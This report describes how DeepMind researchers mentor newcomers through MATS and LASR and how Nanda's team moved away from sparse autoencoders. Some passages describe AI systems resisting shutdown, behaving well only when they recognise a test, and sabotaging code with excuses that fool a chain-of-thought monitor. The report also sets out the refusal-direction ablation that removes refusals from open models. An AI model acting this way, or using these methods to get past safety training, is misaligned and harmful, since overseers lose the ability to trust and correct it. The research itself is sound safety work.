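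Mary Phuong of DeepMind supervised a team of five that spring. Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they act, and the team tested whether a second model could catch sabotage by reading that reasoning. They gave a model coding problems and told it to pursue a harmful side task as well. A weaker but trusted model then checked either the first model's reasoning or only its actions for signs of sabotage. Arnav, Bernabeu-Pérez and colleagues (2025) reported in *Unfaithful Reasoning Can Fool Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* and the full paper that reading the reasoning helped detect subtle sabotage. It could make detection of obvious sabotage worse, because the reasoning sometimes contained a plausible excuse that misled the monitor. Scoring the reasoning and the actions separately, then combining the scores, worked better than scoring either alone.

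The model in this experiment was instructed to misbehave, so the result shows how well a monitor detects sabotage but provides little evidence of how often models would attempt it unprompted.

*LASR Labs* (Riggs and Robertson, 2025) named six supervisors for summer 2025. Phuong returned, and David Lindner, also of DeepMind, joined her. Three others, Joseph Bloom, Jacob Pfau and Charlie Griffin, were at UK AISI, a government institute. The sixth, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, was at Cambridge.

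Elstner, one of the fellows on Lindner's team, has also worked on a framework for studying when AI agents scheme, meaning when they secretly pursue aims that their users or makers would not want. The framework separates features of the agent, such as its instructions and tools, from features of its situation, such as how much is at stake, how closely people are watching, and whether the agent can affect the outcome. The researchers varied these one by one in four realistic settings. This helps a developer tell whether the problem is the instructions, if the agent schemes only when they push it to, or the model itself, if it schemes whenever nobody is watching.

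Most of the summer 2025 projects were about monitoring and controlling AI systems, which is also a large part of what DeepMind's safety staff do. LASR had said the previous October, before announcing any supervisors for the next round, that it was keen on AI control, automated interpretability, oversight and tests of dangerous capabilities. AISI's staff were interested in control as well. LASR probably chose supervisors partly because their interests matched its own.

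LASR's interpretability work also began before it had DeepMind supervisors. At least three of the five papers from summer 2024 examined what happens inside language models, and two of those were on sparse autoencoders, which the DeepMind team was also studying at the time. The best known, "A is for Absorption", examined whether the features found by a sparse autoencoder mean what they appear to mean. A feature that seems to mark words beginning with S may fail to respond to "short" because a feature specific to that word responds instead. Anyone relying on the first feature to find words beginning with S would miss some without knowing it.

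People in London could work on sparse autoencoders in 2024 without a DeepMind supervisor, though the DeepMind team may have helped make the subject popular through its papers and Nanda's teaching.

### Pivotal and ERA

LASR recommends several similar programmes to its applicants, including MATS and two other British ones, the Pivotal Research Fellowship and ERA. ERA, based in Cambridge, gave most of its places to governance in 2024, so DeepMind's technical safety researchers would have had less to supervise there than at MATS. But some DeepMind staff work on governance, and a researcher can mentor a single Pivotal or ERA fellow without many people knowing. Counts based on MATS and LASR are therefore minimum figures for DeepMind mentoring in Britain.

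### Students who also have an academic supervisor

Some fellows are also university students. In summer 2023, 10% of MATS fellows were doing a master's degree and another 10% a PhD, according to Rocket and colleagues. Others start a PhD afterwards. If a student keeps working with a DeepMind mentor, the mentor can become a second supervisor of the student's work without any formal post at the university.

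Patrick Leask was a doctoral student at Durham University, where Noura Al Moubayed is a professor. ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, lists four by Leask and Nanda from 2024 and 2025, all on ways of breaking a model's internal activity into readable parts. Al Moubayed co-wrote three of them. The papers build on each other, and the collaboration lasted much longer than a 12-week fellowship allows.

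An early one was about "stitching" together sparse autoencoders of different sizes. A larger autoencoder has more features, and the researchers wanted to know whether the extra ones contained anything new. They added features from a large autoencoder to a smaller one and checked whether it then reproduced the model's activity more accurately. Some features improved its accuracy, so the smaller autoencoder had been missing information. Others were more specific versions of features it already had.

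The next paper, "Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis", concluded more generally that what counts as one feature depends partly on the size of the autoencoder, which its designer chooses. If sparse autoencoders found the basic units of a model's computation, their features should not split any further. But when the researchers trained a second autoencoder on the features of the first, many of them did split. A feature for Einstein, for example, split into features for science, Germany and fame.

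### A cheaper way to take activations apart

The fourth paper, "Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)" by Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed, appeared at ICML in 2025. It was motivated by the difficulty of training sparse autoencoders for large models, which takes so much computing power that most academic researchers can only use those that companies and other groups have released. The released ones cover a limited set of models.

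An activation is the list of numbers that a model produces at one of its layers when it reads a particular word. Both methods approximate an activation x as a sum of a few entries from a dictionary:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₖdₖ

Each d is a dictionary entry, and each a is the amount of it used. A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary by training for a long time on a huge number of activations. ITDA instead fills the dictionary with activations taken from the model, and finds the amounts with an old technique called matching pursuit.

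Matching pursuit finds the entry that overlaps most with the activation, subtracts as much of that entry as fits, and repeats this on what is left. Multiplying the numbers in matching positions of two lists and adding up the results gives their overlap.

Suppose the dictionary has only two entries, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the new activation is (3, 1). Real activations have thousands of numbers. The overlap is 3 with the first entry and 2.6 with the second, so the method subtracts three times the first entry, leaving (0, 1). This overlaps with the second entry by 0.8, and subtracting 0.8 times that entry leaves (−0.48, 0.36). The squares of these two numbers add up to 0.36, compared with 10 for the original activation, so the two entries account for about 96% of the original sum of squares.

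The researchers built the dictionary by running the model on sample text. When the existing entries still reproduced an activation badly after the permitted number of steps, the researchers added that activation as a new entry. To learn what an entry stands for, someone can look up the word and sentence that produced it.

Building an ITDA dictionary took about 1% of the time and data needed to train a sparse autoencoder. The researchers could build dictionaries for Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest public models of the time, on a single consumer graphics card. The main drawback was that ITDA usually reproduced activations less accurately than sparse autoencoders, though it matched them on some models.

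Because any model can be run on the same sample text, researchers can also use the method to compare which words ended up in each model's dictionary. If two models have 1,000 entries each and share 600, they have 1,400 different entries in all, and their similarity is 600 divided by 1,400, or about 43%. This simple measure outperformed several established ways of comparing networks' internals. Researchers can't use an ordinary sparse autoencoder this way, because one model's learned features have no obvious counterparts in another's.

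ITDA was close to Nanda's interests, since his team had published its own improved kind of sparse autoencoder the year before. The question it addressed also suited a university student without a company's computers, for whom computing costs are a much bigger problem than for a DeepMind employee.

### How years change the supervision

The senior supervisor is normally listed last, so author order gives a rough idea of who led a project. Al Moubayed is last on the ITDA paper, and Nanda is second of three. Nanda is last on the two earlier papers that Al Moubayed co-wrote. This may mean that Leask's university supervisor became more involved over time, though author order can also reflect a private agreement or a courtesy.

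Similarly, Constantin Venhoff, a doctoral student at Oxford, wrote two papers in 2025 with his Oxford professor, Philip Torr, and Nanda. One of them, "Too Late to Recall", examines why a model that handles both pictures and text may recognise the person in a photograph but fail to answer a question that it could answer if the name were written down. Venhoff and his co-authors attributed this to late recognition. A language model looks up facts about a person in its early layers, but the model often did not identify the person in the picture until later ones. Nanda is the last author on both papers, and Torr is second to last on "Too Late to Recall".

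Anna Soligo was a doctoral student at Imperial College London when she worked with Nanda's team on how narrow training can make a model misbehave much more widely. She wrote the resulting ICLR 2026 paper with Edward Turner, Nanda and Nanda's colleague Senthooran Rajamanoharan, and no Imperial professor was an author.

A student who also has a university supervisor depends less on the mentor. A fellow who wants an extension needs the mentor's endorsement, while a doctoral student usually has three or four years of funding and a supervisor whose job is to see the thesis finished. If a DeepMind mentor changes subject or gets too busy, the student can carry on. The student also has time to abandon a bad question, which is hard for a LASR team with 12 weeks to write a paper.

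However, the student has to satisfy two people who may want different things. A professor may care most about whether the papers add up to a thesis, while a company researcher may care most about whether the method works on the newest models. A university student who wants to publish is also usually limited to public models, as Leask was, even when the mentor has access to better ones at work.

These programmes have drawn a supervisor as well as students from Cambridge. Krasheninnikov supervised LASR teams in summer 2025 and winter 2026 while affiliated with the university. Newcomers on his teams learned research from an academic, in a programme where other teams might have a DeepMind supervisor.

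## 2025: How Neel Nanda's stream selects, supervises and places its fellows

Nanda describes his MATS stream at length each time he recruits for it, so it is the best-documented case of a DeepMind researcher mentoring newcomers. In *About Me*, he calls the stream the main way he mentors people. In summer 2025 he was recruiting for a research phase in Berkeley from 5 January to 27 March 2026, though he works in London.

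### A research task instead of a CV

Applicants spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice. They then send Nanda a write-up of what they learned, with a short summary at the top, and may take two more hours to write the summary. General reading beforehand doesn't count towards the limit. The task has grown since winter 2023-24, when it took about ten hours.

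Nanda says the ideal application teaches him something new. An applicant proposes a hypothesis about a model, gathers evidence for and against it, and explains the result clearly. For example, someone who claims that a model stores a fact in one layer might check whether damaging a different layer has the same effect. An applicant who looks only for supporting evidence may write a clear account of a false result. Nanda also wants good judgement in choosing problems, technical skill and a preference for simple methods that work.

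Nanda encourages applicants to use language models throughout, because he wants to know how well they do research with the tools they would use in practice. In 2025 he supplied a file of papers, tutorials and source code to paste into a model. Applicants remain responsible for the result, and he rejects write-ups that read like careless machine output. Since a beginner can now get working code quickly, he probably learns more about applicants' judgement from the task than he did in 2023.

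Nanda says he designed the task to find the most promising people, who may not have the best credentials. The task gives him better evidence than credentials do, but he still uses credentials when he has little time to judge someone. He told 80,000 Hours that strangers who email him should put their most impressive achievements near the top, because he gets more messages than he can answer and has to sort them quickly.

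Other MATS mentors have relied more on experience. In *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, an applicant to the summer 2024 cohort described sending in a CV, answering written questions for 13 mentors, receiving interview invitations from 12 and getting five offers, all in 31 hours. Most interviews lasted 15 to 30 minutes. The applicant concluded that machine-learning research close to a mentor's interests counted for much more than other experience. Nanda commented that his own stream had no interviews and relied heavily on a work task.

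Nanda lists the backgrounds of 33 fellows from his four latest cohorts. Thirteen came from graduate study or postdoctoral work in machine learning, seven were undergraduates, and five had been software engineers. The rest included two traders, a neuroscientist and a former entrepreneur. Of his eight fellows in summer 2025, five had little experience of interpretability. People whom a CV screen might reject can therefore get in through the task, although the largest group had the usual academic training.

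The task favours people with free time, since twelve hours is a lot to spend on applying to one mentor, particularly for someone with a demanding job or children. Nanda tries to make the work useful to people he turns down, and says that some enjoyed it enough to decide on a research career. He also admits that his judgements of potential are "super noisy".

### Five weeks online

About 32 applicants enter the paid, online exploration phase, which in 2025 ran from 29 September to 31 October. Participants work part-time for the first three weeks, reading, attending talks and working together on projects that last a few days. They spend the last two weeks working full-time in pairs on a research sprint. Nanda then picks about eight people for the research phase, based largely on their sprint projects.

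The sprint shows Nanda what a 12-hour task can't, such as whether someone works well with a partner and notices in time that an idea is failing. Participants also have to plan their own days, as they would in the research phase. Nanda warns them that there is only one of him for more than 30 of them, and that what they gain will depend on the effort they put in. He recommends a similar progression to people learning interpretability alone, with at most a month on the basics, then projects of one to five days, and later sprints of one or two weeks, of which they continue only the best.

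About one participant in four gets through, compared with one in three in winter 2023-24. Nanda says some find the competition very stressful, though people are generally friendly, partly because they need partners. Most events take place between 5pm and 8pm British time, which suits people in Europe and America but not in Asia.

Participants who aren't selected can still gain a lot. Nanda reports that the median participant rates the phase as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would have done otherwise. In the summer 2025 round, five people he didn't take found other MATS mentors through taking part, and he helped another eight to ten write papers based on their sprints. An undated version of MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, from a round in which AI Safety Support paid the stipends, listed a $4,800 payment for people rejected after the training.

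Nanda kept the same numbers for the next round. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) gave a deadline of 23 December, an exploration phase in February and early March, and a research phase from 1 June to 21 August. A successful applicant would therefore finish about eight months after applying, with a wait of nearly three months between the two phases. This schedule is easier to fit around a degree than a job.

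### Ninety minutes a week

In the research phase, each pair of fellows works on one paper and meets Nanda for an hour and a half a week. With eight fellows, that makes six hours of meetings, which he told 80,000 Hours he could fit into one evening. He also said that he was bad at getting people to move on, and in July 2025 he had about 16 fellows. If all of them still met him weekly in pairs, the meetings took twelve hours a week on top of his job.

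Nanda often doesn't read the fellows' code and, as he put it, just hopes it isn't full of bugs. He leaves the coding to them and spends meetings on research direction, so he tries to select people who can already work fairly independently.

This saves him time, but the most experienced person on a project may never look at how the fellows produced its numbers. A partner will catch some mistakes, and reviewers and later researchers may catch others. Nanda told Wiblin that the universality paper he supervised in 2023 needed two follow-up papers to correct its errors, and that he thinks he believes the third paper but isn't entirely sure. He did not say that the errors were in the code.

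MATS fellows usually settle on a project with their mentor in the early weeks, according to *Applying to MATS*, and later present a poster at the programme's symposium. In Nanda's stream, much of the choosing happens earlier. Applicants pick their own problem for the application task. Nanda also offers a list of suggestions, which by 2025 had changed along with his interests. He then chooses among the sprint projects. Fellows can propose something unexpected at any stage, and he says he likes surprises, but he decides who continues.

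Fellows in his stream often take an extension of 3 to 12 months, during which they finish their first paper and sometimes write a second. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, roughly 80% of the fellows who applied for an extension in recent cohorts received one, up from 36 of 50 in spring 2024.

### What Nanda teaches about research judgement

Nanda divides a project into three stages, which he calls explore, understand and distil. He says that exploration often takes more than half of an interpretability project, and that many beginners don't realise it is a stage. They feel they are failing because they have no hypothesis yet, or settle on the first interesting thing they find. He suggests asking every day or two whether one has learned anything, and changing tools if not.

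One of his own team's projects shows what he means. Palisade Research, an organisation that demonstrates dangerous behaviour in AI systems, had found that some models resisted being shut down while working on maths problems. Nanda thought the finding might be real self-preservation, but his manager expected it to be boring.

His colleague Senthooran Rajamanoharan explored the question by reading the reasoning the model wrote before acting. The model wrote that it had been told to finish ten problems and could not do so if it was switched off. It also wrote that the shutdown script might be a puzzle it was supposed to solve. Rajamanoharan then hypothesised that the model was confused about which instruction mattered more.

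He then changed the instructions to test this. The resistance disappeared when he told the model that allowing the shutdown was more important than finishing, or that another model would complete the work. He also told it that after it finished he would delete it and replace it with a better model, and asked it to let this happen. It complied, although a model that wanted to survive should have resisted. The team stopped there, without using any of its specialised interpretability tools.

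Nanda concludes from this that newcomers should start with the simplest method that might work and look for one experiment that would separate the competing explanations, since many weaker experiments can leave the question open. The project is also evidence about his approach to mentoring, because anyone with a good open reasoning model could have done it. It is less informative about how to study a model whose written reasoning can't be trusted.

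In *My Research Process*, Nanda tells researchers to be ruthless about dropping less promising directions, but warns that someone who switches all the time will learn nothing. Beginners have little basis for judging whether they are switching too often or too rarely. He tells them not to worry about research taste at first, and to borrow a mentor's if they can. Those without a mentor can start with unambitious projects that they don't mind abandoning.

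Distilling means writing a paper that convinces outsiders of a result the fellows already believe. Nanda thinks readers remember only a few ideas from any paper, so he has fellows choose those ideas and include only the evidence that supports them. He wants the main limitation in the abstract, since many people read nothing else. He argues that honesty also helps the fellows' careers, because experienced researchers notice hype and may later be deciding whom to hire.

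### Evenings, open models and Google's rules

Google DeepMind's role is harder to establish. Nanda has long mentored in the evenings, MATS pays the fellows and covers their computing costs, and his early fellows' paper on universality carried only the programme's logo. He therefore seems to mentor as a private individual, but neither he nor MATS says so in describing the stream, and neither explains what Google asks of employees who mentor.

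SPAR, another programme that offers newcomers research projects under a mentor, lists Gabriel Kulp of RAND, an American research institute. His listing includes a note that he mentors in a personal capacity and that RAND doesn't endorse the project. Rishub Jain of Google DeepMind offers a project on how people and AI systems can work together to spot harmful conversations, and his listing has no such note. DeepMind may support his mentoring, or it may not require a disclaimer.

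Fellows don't need Google's own models for most of this work. Nanda told Wiblin that interpretability takes unusually little computing, because researchers don't have to train a language model, and that much of the best work happens outside the companies. Building the tools can take much more. His team used about 20 petabytes of storage, and roughly as much computing power as GPT-3 took to train, to make sparse autoencoders for Google's open Gemma 2 models. A fellow couldn't do that in twelve weeks but can use the results with little computing once a company releases them.

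DeepMind's safety staff can work directly on Gemini, Google's main commercial model, and know about internal tests that the company doesn't publish. Nanda advises outsiders to aim for results good enough to persuade a company's safety team to test the idea further itself. He says such a team will ask how often a detector raises false alarms on ordinary users, what it costs to run, and how many other teams would have to change their code. Academic papers often don't cover these questions, but a fellow with a DeepMind mentor can hear about them before designing the experiment.

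Neither Nanda nor MATS describes any rule on whether Google reviews papers that its staff write with fellows. The stream depends on publication, and fellows who work on public models have few company secrets to reveal. But Nanda does know some, and presumably has to keep them out of his advice and the papers he co-authors.

### The record Nanda claims

In August 2025 Nanda wrote that over three years he had mentored 50 junior researchers and supervised more than 30 MATS papers, along with 15 papers at top conferences. Seven of his former fellows were doing interpretability research at frontier AI companies, and two others led research teams at UK AISI. These are his own figures, from a text meant to attract applicants. In April he had written in *How I Think About My Research Process* that he had supervised more than 20 papers. Both counts are rounded minimums, so the difference between them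 is not a reliable measure of how many papers he supervised in those four months.

He is also inconsistent about how many fellows publish. He says in one place that all recent fellows have published a paper at a top machine-learning conference as joint first authors, in another that the typical fellow does, and in a footnote that almost all have. He adds in the footnote that many of the 30 papers were too recent to have finished peer review. Most fellows probably do publish, but "all" seems too strong.

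Seven out of 50 is 14%, but some were still in the programme and had not had time to find a job. The figure compares well with the spring 2024 extension, for which MATS could not find one clear case of a fellow who had planned to join a company's safety team and done so. But Nanda was listing successes and doesn't say what the other forty or so went on to do.

One of the papers he names shows what a fellow's project can achieve. Companies train language models to refuse harmful requests. The fellows found a direction in the models' internal activity that was tied to refusing, and removed it. If r is that direction, as a list of numbers with length 1, and x is an activation, the new activation is

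x′ = x − (x · r) r

where x · r is the overlap between the two lists. With r = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (3, 1), the overlap is 2.6, and subtracting 2.6 times r leaves (1.44, −1.08), which has no overlap with r at all. The models then answered requests that they would otherwise have refused.

This is cheap enough that almost anyone with an open model could do it, which is a problem for companies that rely on refusal training to make open models safe. Nanda says the paper prompted projects at several frontier companies, including a paper from Meta on how to fix the weakness.

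### What alumni say helped them

Nanda's record doesn't show whether fellows became better researchers or mainly gained a publication and a well-known referee. A MATS survey of alumni from the third quarter of 2025 bears on this, though it covers every stream. MATS got 123 replies and analysed 106 of them, all from the fourth cohort onwards. The respondents credited these benefits:

| Benefit | Respondents |
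|---|---|
| Better research or technical skill | 32 |
| Stronger CV | 30 |
| Professional contacts | 24 |
| Reference from the mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

The answers add up to 126, so some people named more than one benefit. Skill is the most common single answer, but in an unsigned commentary on these figures, MATS concluded that contacts and a stronger CV dominate and that alumni name skill less often. That conclusion holds only if one combines the answers for CV, contacts and reference, which gives 75, and several of those may come from the same person.

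Alumni also chose whether to reply to the survey, and MATS warns that successful and engaged people are over-represented. MATS counted missing answers as a "no". Its table puts 94% of respondents from the most recent group at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a frontier company, which is possible only if the categories overlap heavily. The employment figures are therefore of little use. The answers about benefits are better evidence, but they show only what satisfied alumni remember.

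An earlier survey had a clearer sample. For *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts in 2024, and 72 people (46%) responded. Ten per cent said the programme had brought forward a publication by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months. Only 8% said it had made a publication much better. Sixteen people reported other results, and several of them had started new research organisations.

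Both surveys suggest that fellows gain more than training from the programme. A fifth of 2025 respondents credited their mentor's reference, and a reference from someone like Nanda, who hires in the same field, may matter more.

### From fellow to colleague to mentor

Nanda has hired from his own stream. Josh Engels was doing a PhD on interpretability and already had several good papers on the subject when he became one of Nanda's fellows. Nanda persuaded him to leave the PhD a few years early and join the DeepMind team. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he thought this was right but that he was "very biased". He also said that he tells people when he isn't sure a job with him is their best option.

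Arthur Conmy has gone further along the same path. He had worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and had done early work on automating the search for circuits, the parts of a network that together carry out a task. He shares first authorship of the 2023 paper "Copy Suppression" with Callum McDougall and Cody Rushing, and Nanda is the last author. He then joined DeepMind, where he was one of the main engineers who first added probes to Gemini. Probes are simple detectors that check a model's internal activity for signs of something, such as a harmful request. He also ran the applied interpretability team and had his own MATS stream.

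According to Nanda, Conmy and Engels both had several strong papers when they joined his stream, and they say he still added "a fair amount of value". A beginner who does well in the stream should not expect to follow them straight into DeepMind.

MATS's *Arthur Conmy* describes a more hands-on mentor than Nanda. Conmy holds an hour of group meetings a week, often arranges extra ones, and helps with obstacles in between. He looks for people who work fast, because he finds it easier to steer a project than to teach speed. He talks through project ideas with new fellows and tries to pair them with others, including his earlier fellows who are on extensions. A newcomer may therefore learn much of the daily work from someone who started a few months before. Conmy had already helped lead two papers through MATS, one on interpreting models that reason in writing and one on getting models to reveal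 knowledge that researchers had trained them to hide.

Conmy also interviews people from Nanda's sprint whom Nanda doesn't take. Nanda's 12-hour task is therefore a first filter for a second mentor, who was once Nanda's fellow and until recently worked under him. This gives applicants more places and another chance after a narrow miss. But more of the people entering the field have now passed the same test, designed by one person with strong views on what good interpretability looks like. Conmy still makes his own choices, using interviews and putting more weight on speed.

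The two UK AISI team leaders could extend the same influence into government research, since AISI staff already supervise at LASR. But Nanda doesn't say whether these two take fellows. According to a later version of MATS's *Arthur Conmy*, he had left DeepMind for Anthropic but was still mentoring in London and interviewing people from Nanda's sprint.

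## 2025 to 2026: The DeepMind team changes its research agenda, and what its fellows then study

Nanda judges applications and sprint projects by his own idea of good interpretability research, and he changed that idea while running the stream. His team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It cut this work back in 2025, and that December it announced that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. The change makes it possible to test his influence on newcomers, because if he decides what they study, their papers should have changed subject too.

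### Sparse autoencoders and probes

A person usually can't read any meaning into a single number in an activation. An SAE rewrites the activation as amounts of a much larger set of features, and most of the amounts are zero. It first computes the amounts:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

Here x is the activation, W is a grid of weights, b is a list of offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. The SAE then rebuilds the activation from the amounts:

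x̂ = Df + c

Each column of D is the direction belonging to one feature, and c is another list of offsets. Training adjusts all four over a huge number of activations, so as to make this loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The squared distance between x and x̂ penalises poor reconstruction, and the sum of the amounts penalises using many features. The designer chooses λ, the weight on that sum. The designer also fixes the length of each direction, because training could otherwise avoid the penalty by shrinking the amounts and lengthening the directions.

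Suppose x is (3, 1) and the SAE has one feature for each of the two numbers. With both features it rebuilds x perfectly, and the amounts add up to 4. With only the feature for 3, the squared error is 1 and the amount is 3. If λ is 0.5, the loss is 2 with both features and 2.5 with one, so training favours keeping both. If λ is 2, the loss is 8 with both and 7 with one, so training favours dropping the smaller feature. This makes the SAE easier to interpret but removes some information.

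Nobody tells an SAE which concepts to look for, so it may find some that its users had not thought of. A linear probe works the other way round. The researcher picks a concept, collects examples with and without it, and trains a detector:

p = σ(w · x + b)

where w is a list of weights, b is now a single number, and σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) describes an even cruder version and calls it "the dumbest possible technique". The researcher gets the model to think of cats in various contexts and averages the activations. In a model with three neurons, the average might be (0.8, 0, 0.35). A new activation of (0.9, 0.2, 0.4) has an overlap of 0.86 with it, and (0.1, 0.9, 0) has an overlap of 0.08, so the first text is probably about cats.

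Researchers can also train a probe on only a few of an SAE's features f instead of on x. They hoped that such an SAE probe would be more reliable, because each feature is supposed to stand for a real concept, so the probe should be less likely to pick up a coincidental pattern in its training examples.

### The negative results

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), who worked on Nanda's team, tested this hope in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests, then tested them on a different kind of request. According to an anonymous reader's notes on the post, the new requests used jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safety training) that were not in the training examples. A company faces the same problem when attackers invent a jailbreak after it has built its detector.

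The SAE probes did worse than ordinary linear probes, which took little compute and were, according to the notes, nearly perfect. The team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority "for the moment", citing this result and parallel work.

Some of that parallel work probably came from newcomers. Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels, whom Nanda later hired from the MATS stream, were both at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when they led *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), a study with Nanda, Rajamanoharan and the physicist Max Tegmark. They looked for conditions in which SAE probes should have an advantage. Besides ordinary conditions, they tried scarce training data, classes of very unequal size, wrong labels, and test examples that differed from the training ones. A probe trained on thousands of raw numbers can easily go wrong with thirty examples, whereas an SAE probe might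 need very few if the SAE already has a feature for the concept.

SAE probes sometimes beat standard probes on individual datasets. But a detector can combine several kinds of probe, so a new kind is useful only if it improves the combination. Kantamneni and colleagues found no way of adding SAE probes to the standard ones that consistently beat the standard ones alone. SAEs had also looked promising for spotting misleading patterns in a dataset, finding badly labelled data, and building probes that read several words at once, but simple methods did about as well at all three.

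In a follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers called their results "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months before. They wrote that SAEs had repeatedly impressed them, but that the advantage disappeared once they looked hard for a strong baseline (a simpler method to compare against). The result is more convincing because they had wanted SAEs to work, and so had little reason to strengthen the simpler methods.

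Both studies tested detection of a concept the researchers already had in mind, the task at which a probe should be strongest. Their results are much weaker evidence about finding concepts nobody was looking for. Kantamneni and colleagues did not rule out that SAEs help with other tasks.

### "A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability"

On 1 December 2025 the team set out its new agenda in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). The team said it had turned from complete reverse-engineering to problems that matter for making artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. AGI is, roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Three of the eight people who wrote the agenda (Engels, Arthur Conmy and Bilal Chughtai) had been Nanda's MATS fellows.

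The team blamed its slow progress with SAEs on having measured the wrong thing. It had built SAEs that reconstructed activations more accurately for a given number of features, but it couldn't say how useful a lower error was unless the error reached zero, which it showed no sign of doing. Larger SAEs kept finding things that smaller ones had missed, as Leask and Nanda's stitching experiments had also shown.

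Other obstacles were unrelated to SAEs. When a researcher disables one part of a model, other parts can compensate, so the experiment doesn't show what the disabled part normally does. Modern models also write long chains of reasoning and use tools over many steps, so researchers have far more to explain than the choice of a single next word.

Their remedy starts from a "North Star", a goal that would help make AGI safe, and a "proxy task", something researchers can measure today that tracks it. Their main example came from Anthropic. Its tests had found no misaligned behaviour at all in the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations. In its simplest form the method takes two prompts that differ mainly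 in the concept of interest and subtracts one activation from the other:

v = x(test) − x(real)

The researchers then run the model with x − αv in place of x, where α sets the strength. Lindsey's team used a single pair of prompts, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to roughly 8%. Nanda and colleagues considered whether the vector might contain something related to misalignment itself, in which case subtracting it would have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it, but they thought this unlikely. They noted that SAEs had not beaten the vector, despite the effort the field had put into them.

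A proxy task can also test how well researchers understand a model. For example, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and colleagues who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. But a proxy can mislead. A lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" would score well but miss models that lie without writing that they will.

The rest is practical advice. Researchers should start with simple methods, as Nanda tells his fellows to. They may follow their curiosity for a fixed period, ideally two weeks, but should then show that their insight helps with some task or move on. They may extend this period once.

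Nanda and colleagues also set a higher standard for projects on toy models, small old language models such as GPT-2 Small, and models specially built to misbehave, because the findings may not carry over to advanced systems. "A Toy Model of Universality", one of the first papers from Nanda's stream, would have needed a much stronger justification under that standard.

The team dropped research on making SAEs more accurate for its own sake, but still considered SAEs good for discovery. It cited a paper by Javier Ferrando, Oscar Balcells Obeso, Rajamanoharan and Nanda that used SAEs to find a model's internal signals for whether it knew facts about a person or thing.

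### The critics and the authors' answers

Richard Ngo, who works on theories of agency, objected to this reasoning in the replies to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. He wrote that talk of impact, comparative advantage and work that pays off within ten years "steers people away from making important scientific contributions". He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. He also feared that work meant to make models safer might drift into producing evidence to persuade politicians and heads of AI companies.

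Rohin Shah, a DeepMind safety researcher whom the authors thanked for having been right before them, replied that most progress comes from small steps. He thought that monitoring models' written reasoning and limiting the damage they can do could prevent a catastrophe. Ngo then accepted that some of his wording had been careless, and said that such work might reduce the risk but relied on luck. Another commenter pointed out that open-ended curiosity had also produced much of the AI progress that safety researchers now worry about.

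The authors had expected something like Ngo's objection. They agreed that the biggest discoveries may come from undirected work, said their team disagreed about how much of it to do, and wanted some of the field to continue with it. Their claim was about the next researcher to join. They thought curiosity-driven work attracted more people than its value justified, because researchers enjoy it. But they found it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering was overcrowded, which weakens their advice.

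The disagreement matters less for a fellow than for a professor. A fellow with twelve weeks to produce a paper will not spend years on a theory, whatever the mentor believes, and a two-week limit on exploration suits a short fellowship. Ngo's worry applies more to fellows' later careers, if they keep the habits of the fellowship.

A commenter who wanted more work on artificial settings raised a different objection. Future models may try to deceive their testers, and today's mostly don't, so researchers may learn more from a model built to resist a certain test than from an ordinary one. The commenter's example was an interrogation trick in which researchers write the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and let it continue. The trick works now but may fail on cleverer models. One of the authors replied that an artificial model could be useful for testing one narrow,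 expected problem, but doubted that findings from exploring such a model freely would hold elsewhere. Their views ended up fairly close.

In 2026 a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to the proxy tasks. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability researchers do the extra work of studying a model's internals and then compete with methods that don't require it, so the research that survives is whatever scored well, whether or not it improved anyone's understanding. The DeepMind team's examples partly answer this, because discovering a hidden goal tests understanding. But such tests are harder to design than a detection score, and a beginner in a hurry will probably choose the score.

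### Counting the papers

ML Anthology lists 46 publications by Nanda from 2022 to 2026. Ten are second versions of other papers on the list, usually a workshop version of a later conference paper. Another four don't help in studying newcomers: a 2022 paper on another subject, his own paper on grokking, a paper written entirely by DeepMind staff, and a survey with 29 authors. That leaves 32.

The table counts each paper once, in the year of its earliest listed version, and sorts it by the subject in its title. If a title mentions SAEs or a closely related method (transcoders, crosscoders, sparse feature circuits or ITDA), the paper counts under SAEs, even if it also covers other subjects.

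| Subject | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs and close relatives | 0 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| Circuits, neurons and other internal structure | 3 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Models' written reasoning | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Behaviour after fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Behaviour when a model suspects a test | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 12 | 12 | 5 |

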